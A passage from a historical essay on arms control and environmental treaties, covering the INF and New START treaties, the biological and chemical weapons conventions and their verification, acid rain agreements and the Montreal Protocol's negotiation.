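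The two countries resumed talks in 1985, and by then American engineers were working on a narrower kind of inspection. The Soviet factory that had made the SS-20 also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. Inspectors at the factory gate could X-ray each container to measure the second stage without opening the container or revealing other details of the missile. In late 1983, soon after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon had asked for ways to monitor factory gates, and the laboratory turned to specific designs in 1986.

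Soviet views of secrecy also changed after Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. At a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreign inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The politicians outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had begun to call the American demands harmless, and later wrote that opposition to inspections was basically an effort to hide weaknesses. Inspections also gave Gorbachev a way to supervise his own arms industry. By 1987 his negotiators were offering access to the inside of missile factories, when the Americans were asking only for access to the gates.

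Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It required the Soviet Union and the United States to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed almost 2,700, including many they had only recently deployed. Few arms treaties have so clearly made states give up weapons they already had. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction, made short-notice visits and continuously monitored the gate of one factory in each country.

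The scanner made the treaty safer for both sides, but it cannot have been the main cause. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any INF agreement also restrict Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, which removed the largest remaining obstacle. Soviet attitudes to inspection also changed for political reasons. The missiles and factories were the same, but new leaders judged that their secrets mattered less. In terms of the model, the expected harm from openness fell because different people were estimating it. This makes the technology argument harder to test, since an observer in 1983 could not have predicted the new estimate by studying the weapons.

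The two governments negotiated before they trusted each other. Talks resumed while relations were still hostile, and in September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about Soviet intentions. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, thinks this doubt probably helped bring about the treaty. Relations improved during the negotiations, and progress in each encouraged progress in the other.

### Agreement and withdrawal under American predominance

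The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) took nine years to negotiate, with a break after the Soviet walkout. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. The treaty required both sides to make large cuts in their long-range warheads, accept inspections and exchange detailed data. Sokov argues that missile defence slowed the talks, and that the Soviet Union could sign because Reagan's space shield had plainly failed.

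Critics of arms control regard 1988 to 1998 as the easy period. In *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (Edelman 2021), published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, Edelman calls those years a supposed golden era and writes that it was relatively easy to cap and then reduce the arsenals once the ideological conflict was over. But better relations did not guarantee success even then. START II, signed in 1993, never came into force, and talks on a START III failed between 1998 and 2000, partly over missile defence.

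The ABM Treaty ended in the same favourable conditions. American officials had begun to worry about missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited missile defence, but Russia would not agree. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave, using the withdrawal clause that the Pentagon had insisted on thirty years earlier. American predominance made this treaty easier to leave. Maurer points out that its hawkish supporters had been waiting for the technology to improve and the rival to weaken, and by then both had happened.

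US–Russian relations survived the withdrawal. In May 2002 Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. Edelman cites the quick negotiation as a sign of remaining goodwill. But Bush had announced a cut to that range six months earlier, without asking for a treaty, and the new treaty had no inspections of its own. The treaty is the best example in this history of Gray's claim that friendly states sign treaties that matter little.

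### How the INF Treaty failed

Relations worsened after 2003, with the Iraq War and a series of popular uprisings in former Soviet republics that Putin blamed on Washington. Russia objected to the INF Treaty mostly because China, Pakistan and Iran were building the types of missiles that Russia and the United States had given up. In 2005 the Russian defence minister protested so strongly that his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, joked that Russia could leave first and the United States would follow. In 2007 the two governments invited all other countries to join the treaty, but none did.

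According to Edelman, Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop missiles with ranges the treaty forbade. Inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the United States detected the missile tests through its own intelligence. American officials spent more than five years, under two presidents, trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia denied the violation and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

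Russia's cheating was detected, but punishment did not stop it, and the inequality helps to explain why. A cheater risks losing S, the savings from the deal, and those savings had shrunk for Russia as its neighbours armed. In the numerical example, cutting S from 4 to 2 raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from about 12 per cent to 36 per cent, and if S fell far enough, even certain detection would not deter it. The growth of China's arsenal also gave Washington a reason to want such missiles again, so by 2019 neither government had much reason to save the treaty.

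### New START and its expiry

Dmitry Medvedev and Barack Obama signed New START in April 2010, during a brief improvement in relations after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, though it counted a bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are on a missile, so the treaty allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year.

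New START outlasted good US–Russian relations by more than a decade. It was in force when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020 and they never resumed, but the two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but both sides said they would stay within the limits. A sudden build-up would have been hard to hide, because loading extra warheads on to missiles takes time.

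Sokov argued in 2019 that treaties of unlimited duration, such as the ABM and INF treaties, age badly, and that agreements which need renewal are more likely to survive. New START had a fixed term, allowed only one extension, and expired on 5 February 2026. Renewal gives governments a chance to update a treaty, but it also lets a treaty end without anyone breaking it.

Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China, Kommersant reported in August 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, a source told Kommersant there was no dialogue at all. According to the Russian state news service Vesti (2026), Gennady Gatilov,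 Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Gatilov was blaming Washington for the treaty's end, so his claim is one side's account.

In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said the statement would not force any country to comply.

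Trump called Putin "my friend" in Shenzhen and had recently rejected new sanctions on Russia, so personal hostility between the leaders is not holding up a treaty. Sokov wrote that restarting arms control would take only a political decision, which is true but doesn't explain why nobody has made it. One reason is that Washington now wants China included. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that this gives Beijing less motive to accept limits. The Soviet Union was similarly behind in 1964, and it agreed to freeze launchers only after it had caught up.

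## Biological and chemical weapons bans since 1972

Satellite images could be used to count missile silos, but not to distinguish a vaccine plant from one that grows anthrax for bombs, or a pesticide factory from one that makes nerve gas. Governments have nevertheless completely banned biological and chemical weapons in treaties that nearly every country has joined. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first missile agreements, and it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, a year after the Soviet Union dissolved. It requires members to declare their weapons and relevant factories and to accept regular inspections, and it lets any member demand an inspection of almost any site.

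Relations between Washington and Moscow were good when each ban was signed, so we cannot learn from them whether rivals can sign such treaties when relations are poor. They are more useful for comparing what governments did after signing.

### A ban that cost Washington nothing

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their manufacture. Diplomats usually discussed the two together until 1968, when Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. Armies had used gas on a large scale and still stored thousands of tonnes of it, so a chemical ban would be harder. The Soviet Union opposed the split until March 1971.

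By then the United States had already given up its biological weapons. President Nixon renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Nixon's government argued that the effects of germ weapons were unpredictable and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack.

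American biological weapons worked by the time Nixon ended the programme. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the programme, notes that it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Trials at sea in the 1960s had shown that an aircraft could spread an infectious agent over a very large area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had a better argument for stopping than that the weapons were ineffective. He argued that germ weapons were potentially cheap, and that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had no interest in showing poorer countries how to kill on the same scale.

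The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Research on vaccines and defences remains legal. Whether a laboratory complies therefore depends largely on what its government intends, a problem the Acheson–Lilienthal report had tried to avoid in 1946. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Britain had wanted the UN secretary-general to investigate alleged use, but the superpowers left this out of their text.

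American officials knew they could not verify compliance with the 1972 ban on biological weapons. They accepted it because they thought a cheater would gain little against a country with nuclear weapons, and because the United States had no biological weapons left to trade for inspections. Their reasoning made sense if Soviet leaders valued the weapons as little as they did.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

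The Soviet Union, which had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, greatly expanded the work after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. About two years later, the government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drugs enterprise. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Estimates of the whole programme's staff, including the army's laboratories, run as high as about 60,000 people. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later known as Ken Alibek, said that the plant he had run at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a year of war, and that the military kept tonnes of smallpox virus.

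Moscow did all this while serving as one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's documents. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding a programme too. The treaty gave them no way to find out.

The outside world learned of the Soviet programme through an accident and from defectors. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. Meselson changed his mind after visiting in 1992, when his team established that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

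Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme in detail. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev in private but said little in public, partly because they did not want to weaken him or upset ongoing arms talks. Good relations thus made it harder to hold the Soviet Union to the Biological Weapons Convention, which was a product of détente in the early 1970s.

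The two Western governments were allowed to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts blocked access to some rooms and denied having an offensive programme, but the visitors left convinced that one existed. Alibek joined a return visit to American sites that December and concluded that the United States really had ended its own programme. He emigrated there the next year.

In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, and banned further offensive work. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits petered out by the mid-1990s, before any Western team had entered the Russian army's biological laboratories.

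The convention did not visibly make either superpower give up weapons that it had or was building. The United States had already stopped, and the Soviet Union did not stop until its government collapsed. The effect on other countries may have been larger. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006 as CBW Events, argues in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that germ weapons never spread as widely as commentators had feared, and that the convention had a major part in this. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention's effect is hard to establish because many of these governments might never have wanted the weapons.

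### How inspectors check a chemical factory

Formal work on the chemical ban began in Geneva in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections anywhere on a member's territory, and the Soviet Union seemed certain to refuse. In 1987 Moscow accepted inspections with no right of refusal, and American officials began to worry about their own secrets, as they had in the talks on medium-range missiles. Britain worked out much of the compromise, known as managed access.

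Members declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and commercial factories that handle certain listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague then sends inspectors. It keeps some at the sites where members destroy weapons, and before the pandemic it inspected about 240 commercial plants a year.

A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected government cannot refuse, and it takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council to stop the visit. The government must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. During that time it may negotiate over what the team will see. Under managed access, it may:

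- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present

The last measure also protects companies during routine inspections. The inspectors' instruments compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals, so they can show that a nerve agent is absent without revealing the recipe for a new pesticide. Like the X-ray scanner at the missile factory, they reveal little beyond what is needed to check compliance with the treaty. The American chemical industry, which had helped to work out the procedures, supported the convention.

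Some fears about inspections remained despite managed access. The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. But the law that put it into effect the next year allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad, neither of which the treaty gives countries the right to do. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, even when publicly accusing another of keeping chemical weapons.

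### The chemical record

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia had some 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the treaty's deadlines by years. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munitions in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, completing the destruction of all declared stocks, which inspectors monitored.

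The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention achieved far more than the biological convention, but it was not the only reason the United States destroyed its chemical weapons. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985 because the weapons were old and beginning to leak. The treaty required the United States to destroy the rest, bound Russia to destroy its own stockpile, and let each country check that the other was doing so.

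Syria is the worst violator. In August 2013 its forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. Under the threat of American air strikes, and after a deal between Washington and Moscow, Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. Its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. It also used chlorine repeatedly, which inspectors could not have removed from the country because ordinary industry needs it. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN-backed investigation that had blamed Syria. The OPCW's members then voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

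Russia has faced accusations of using chemical weapons since 2018, when a Soviet-designed Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. In July 2026 the British government imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and a poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The United States has also accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Russia denies all the accusations.

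Russia's case shows more about inspection than Syria's does. Less than six months before the Novichok attack on Skripal, inspectors correctly certified that Russia's declared stock was gone. But an assassin needs only a few grams, and the treaty's lists did not include Novichok agents until members added them in 2019, although a Russian chemist had revealed their existence before the treaty opened for signature. Inspections can detect a stockpile large enough for a war much more easily than a small secret laboratory.

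The ban has survived the violations. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's use of gas did not lead many other states to use chemical weapons, and they argue that the effect of cheating depends partly on how the other members respond.

Neither treaty's signing date marks when states began to restrain themselves. The 1972 biological weapons ban was quick to negotiate because it required so little, and the Soviet Union could sign it while planning to break it. The chemical weapons ban took more than twelve years because governments were arguing over what foreigners could see. Those arguments made signing harder, but they produced a commitment that was difficult to ignore on a large scale. Judging cooperation by the number of signatures would make the two treaties look similar.

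### The protocol that Washington rejected

Yeltsin's admission made the biological convention's lack of verification hard to ignore. From 1995 its members met in Geneva to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would add it. International Information Programs (2001), a US government news service, described a 218-page draft that the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Toth, had compiled from a 343-page text full of disputed passages. Under the draft, members would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and be able to demand an investigation of a suspected violation.

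On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), the main reasons were that the protocol would not improve America's ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Mahley added that no changes to the mechanisms could make them work. Rissanen (2001) pointed out in *BWC Protocol Bulletin* that he was rejecting further negotiation as well as the draft.

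The American argument about verification had some force. A cheater can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample in ordinary drug-industry equipment, and can clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel 2025) reports that some specialists now doubt that true verification is possible, because an observer cannot immediately distinguish legitimate research from a covert weapons programme.

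Supporters replied that the protocol could deter cheating without proving innocence, by making governments less confident that they could hide it. The theory of cheating on missile limits suggests that a chance of detection well short of certainty can be enough if the weapon takes time to build and the cheater has something to lose. The 1991 visits also weaken the claim that visitors learn nothing, since the hosts had every chance to hide evidence and still convinced no one. But those visitors had Pasechnik's account to guide them, and routine visitors would not have had a defector's help.

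The objection that inspections would expose secrets was harder to answer for biological weapons than it had been for chemical ones. A pesticide company can let inspectors test for nerve agents without showing them its product, but a biotechnology company's product may be the organism itself, and identifying the strain could reveal a trade secret. The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that it had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small plant from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether others could do so undetected. Officials called the projects defensive, but inspectors might have found them hard to tell from the early stages of an offensive programme, and a rival would have learned from inspections how American defences worked.

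The talks ended without agreement on 18 August. That December the United States asked a conference of the members to end the negotiating group's mandate. According to the Arms Control Association, it was the only country in favour. The conference broke up and resumed a year later with a modest programme of annual meetings.

The United States may not have been the only obstacle. Some members wanted the protocol to weaken Western export controls on biological equipment, and were holding up agreement until it did. Even so, the members had a compromise text, and the United States, the most powerful country, ended work on it.

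If cooperation needs a dominant power, 2001 should have been a favourable time for it. No state came close to American military or economic strength, and relations with Russia and China were workable. Yet the United States, which had pressed for tough chemical weapons inspections when the Soviet Union was still its rival, rejected an inspection system for biological weapons. One explanation is that its dominance gave it more to lose from inspections. It had the largest biotechnology industry and the largest biological defence programme, so inspectors had more to learn there than anywhere else. It also had less to fear from a rival's germ weapons than in 1972, and its leaders thought they could deal with small hostile states by other means. That December they announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty so that it could build defences against such states' missiles. A self-interested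 dominant power of the kind Krasner described would reject rules that harmed its interests more than they helped. But then the theory predicts agreement only on rules that the dominant power already wants.

The negotiating group also worked by consensus. Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that without this requirement the group could have carried on after the Americans dropped out, as several delegations wanted. The remaining countries would then have had to decide whether a protocol was worth having without the largest industry it was meant to cover.

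### Talks in 2025 and 2026

The members did not return to verification for two decades, and by then relations were far worse. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine and accused the United States of running weapons laboratories there, a conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) record in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that the group's mandate covers "possible legally binding measures". They count the Russian charges among the events that brought members back to verification.

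By late 2025 all three major powers were speaking in favour of verification. In September President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. In November China published a policy paper calling for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, as Guthrie noted in CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). He also asked how anyone could trust an AI system whose reasoning they could not follow, and whether a shared system might leak classified information used to train it. Fluegel found no further American action by December. The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, criticised the proposal in a post titled *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025).

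Public support of this kind commits a government to very little. China could call for a binding protocol knowing that Washington was unlikely to accept one, much as Stalin had proposed a ban on atomic bombs. When the working group met in August 2026, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in earlier sessions. But the disputes do not always follow great-power rivalry. Exporting and importing countries are still arguing about controls on biological materials and equipment, as they were in 2001, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this among the most contested questions. On one passage about transparency, the United States and Iran both asked for more time.

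By the end of that session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least provisionally. This is less progress than it sounds, because the draft would not create a verification system. It would set up one body to review scientific developments, another to help poorer members, and a group to discuss verification. According to CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025), a 2025 proposal would have that group meet for twenty days a year at a cost of about $600,000, roughly 30 per cent of the convention's annual budget.

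The working group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it must report to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

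## Acid rain, ozone and climate treaties

A government that cuts its sulphur emissions does not weaken its army, and inspecting a refrigerator factory reveals few military secrets. If rivalry blocks arms agreements mainly because inspections reveal such secrets, environmental treaties should depend less on great-power relations. They can still fail because every country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it pays for it, a problem Kindleberger described in economics.

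| Agreement | Great-power relations | Binding limits on pollution | United States | Soviet Union or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution convention, 1979 | Détente failing | None | Joined | Soviet Union joined |
| Sulphur protocol, 1985 | Tense, first signs of a thaw | 30% cut | Stayed out | Soviet Union joined |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | US–Soviet thaw | 50% cut, later a full ban | Joined | Soviet Union joined in 1988, China in 1991 |
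| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | US predominance | Industrial countries only | Never ratified | China joined, with no limit |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | US–China friction | None | In and out, most recently out in January 2026 | China joined in 2016 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Friction, then open rivalry | 80–85% cut | Joined in 2022 | China joined in 2021 |

### Acid rain and détente

Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories turns into acid in the air and comes down in the rain, often in another country. By the early 1970s, scientists in Norway and Sweden were blaming foreign pollution for killing the fish in their lakes. Neither country could solve the problem alone, because the sulphur came from both sides of the Iron Curtain.

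Some historians have credited Brezhnev with starting East–West cooperation on air pollution, but Rachel Rothschild, a historian at New York University, credits Norwegian scientists and environment officials. According to *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016), the university's summary of her research, the Norwegians had to overcome Soviet reluctance to disclose the locations of power plants and to accept measuring stations on Soviet territory. Even acid rain involved some military secrecy, but a European monitoring programme still began work in 1977. Norway used the contacts it had made to win Eastern support for a treaty and then to bring Western polluters into the talks.

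Détente gave these scientists a forum. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a set of promises about borders, trade and human rights that was the high point of détente in Europe. The preamble of the later treaty, as published by InforMEA, a UN database of environmental agreements, refers to the Act's chapter on the environment.

Thirty-two states signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in November 1979. The talks took place during détente and ended six weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, places the signing "at the height of the Cold War". The members promised only to try to reduce pollution, without figures or dates. East and West quarrelled over whether the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, could join in its own right.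 A European Commission document of that year, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1979)483* (1979), records "stiff opposition" from the Soviet Union and its allies, and strong support from the United States.

Countries agreed to binding cuts when great-power relations were worse. In March 1984, four months after the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks, ten Western governments pledged to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, and the Soviet Union joined them within months. The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985) turned the pledge into law. It was signed in Helsinki on 8 July, four months before Reagan and Gorbachev first met.

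Cost and damage at home predicted a government's position on the sulphur protocol better than its alliance did. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and so did Poland, a Soviet ally. All three burned a great deal of coal. West Germany had opposed strict limits until 1982, when it found that its own forests were dying.

The protocol is still weak evidence that rivals can cooperate in tense years. The United States did not sign it, and several members were already cutting sulphur for their own reasons. France, for example, was building nuclear power stations. The protocol also let a country cut either its total emissions or only the amount that crossed its borders. The second option suited the Soviet Union, because most of its pollution fell on its own territory.

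### The science of ozone and the American position

From the 1930s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics because the gases were stable, non-toxic and cheap. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists in California, argued that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

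This was still mostly theory when formal talks on limits began in December 1986. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. In 1985 British scientists had reported that about 40 per cent of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring, but no model had predicted this, and most scientists regarded it as an anomaly.

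Rowland told reporters that the ozone hole "changed everything", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Militello (2019) says in *The Battle of Montreal* that the hole had a negligible effect on the negotiations. Both can be true, because the negotiators could leave the hole out of their calculations while the publicity made it harder for politicians to oppose a treaty.

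The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The EEC had done less and became the world's largest producer of CFCs. Britain, France and Italy led the resistance to international controls. Benedick's team once found an official EEC instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. Militello argues that the American government used the treaty to impose its existing domestic level of protection on the rest of the world.

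American companies had a practical reason to accept international limits on CFCs. The Clean Air Act let the government regulate any substance likely to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof, and the State Department expected the courts to order cuts if the treaty talks failed. National cuts would have hurt American firms but not their European competitors. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted such limits.

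Reagan's cabinet was split over cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals. A group led by Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, doubted the science and opposed deep cuts. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers, identifies a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers as the turning point. The council had been sceptical of regulation, but in May 1987 it estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times the cost. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worth the money. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 to call for a cut of at least 50 per cent, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers, but six days later he approved every position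 the State Department wanted.

### What Montreal required

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The text published in UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) required members to:

- freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989
- cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998
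- freeze their use of halons, gases that put out fires, from 1992

The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent, while the EEC, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed anything beyond 20 per cent. The American government was the more cautious party on halons. Because armed forces used them, the Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* told the delegation to accept no more than a freeze.

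Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports its own production and trade, and no international inspectors check the reports. Atmospheric measurements can still reveal a large violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

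Governments also had to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, where factories could have gone on making CFCs and taken the members' customers. The U.S. State Department called such countries "pollution havens" in an October 1987 cable to its embassies, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. It also barred members from subsidising CFC plants in non-member countries.

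These trade limits became more effective as membership grew. A producer outside the protocol would have lost little if only a few small countries had joined, but the protocol could come into force only after eleven countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, a State Department memorandum, put the United States and the EEC at about 30 per cent of that consumption each. So within a year of the protocol's start, a country that stayed out would be unable to sell CFCs to most of the market.

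### The clause for Soviet plants

The Soviet Union was building CFC plants under its five-year plan and did not want to freeze production before they opened. Article 2 of the protocol allowed a country to add the output of unfinished plants to its 1986 figure if it met four conditions:

- it had begun building the plants, or signed contracts for them, before 16 September 1987
- its national legislation had provided for them before 1 January 1987
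- it would finish them by the end of 1990
- the extra output would not raise its consumption above half a kilogram per person

The text did not name the Soviet Union, but according to the report for the president that accompanied Sofaer and Negroponte's memorandum, the clause would let Moscow include its planned expansion. The Soviet Union would then make the same percentage cuts as everyone else, but from a higher starting point.

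### Payments to developing countries

China and India used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need many more as people bought refrigerators. Developing countries with low consumption could delay the cuts for ten years. Neither government was satisfied, because they would still have to buy substitutes from the companies that had sold them CFCs. Benedick remembered an Indian diplomat telling him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." A press report of a later conference, reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, said the two countries accounted for about 10 per cent of world production and use and described both as unwilling to sign.

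In June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries switch. President George H. W. Bush's government had opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

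Trade limits made staying out expensive, while the fund made joining affordable. The fund has also cost donors relatively little, a few billion dollars since 1990. In 2009, by comparison, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year for climate change.

China joined the Montreal Protocol two years after the killings around Tiananmen Square, while American sanctions were still in place. Good relations therefore do not explain its decision, though relations were not hostile enough to prevent it. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol.

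### American weight, the thaw or cheap substitutes

The United States proposed the trade limits, and its embassies pressed governments around the world to ratify. Congress was drafting trade penalties for countries that would not share the burden. But the EEC consumed as much and could have kept the protocol from coming into force, which is one reason the Americans settled for a 50 per cent cut instead of 95. American influence mattered because the government wanted a treaty, and it wanted one partly because the benefits to Americans were so much larger than the costs. Two years earlier the same government had refused to sign the sulphur protocol, which would have cost American power companies a lot.

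The US–Soviet thaw came early enough to have helped the ozone treaty. On 15 September 1987, the day before the treaty was adopted, the two governments signed an agreement to set up centres for reducing the risk of nuclear war. Yet the hardest bargaining was between the United States and its European allies. In one late dispute, over an American proposal that critics said would give trade rivals a veto, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported that the Soviet Union supported Washington while Canada and France opposed it. The joint statement from that December's summit, published by the Reagan Library (1987), announced joint US–Soviet studies of the ozone layer, but the treaty was already complete. The thaw may have made Moscow quicker to sign, but Moscow's main objection concerned factories, and a paragraph about them settled it.

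Cheap substitutes for CFCs did not yet exist for most uses when the Montreal Protocol was signed, so they explain less about the signing than people often assume. DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in September 1987 that alternatives were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much. Industry could achieve the 20 per cent cut with existing recycling and conservation methods. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted the extra 30 per cent because it would force companies to develop alternatives.

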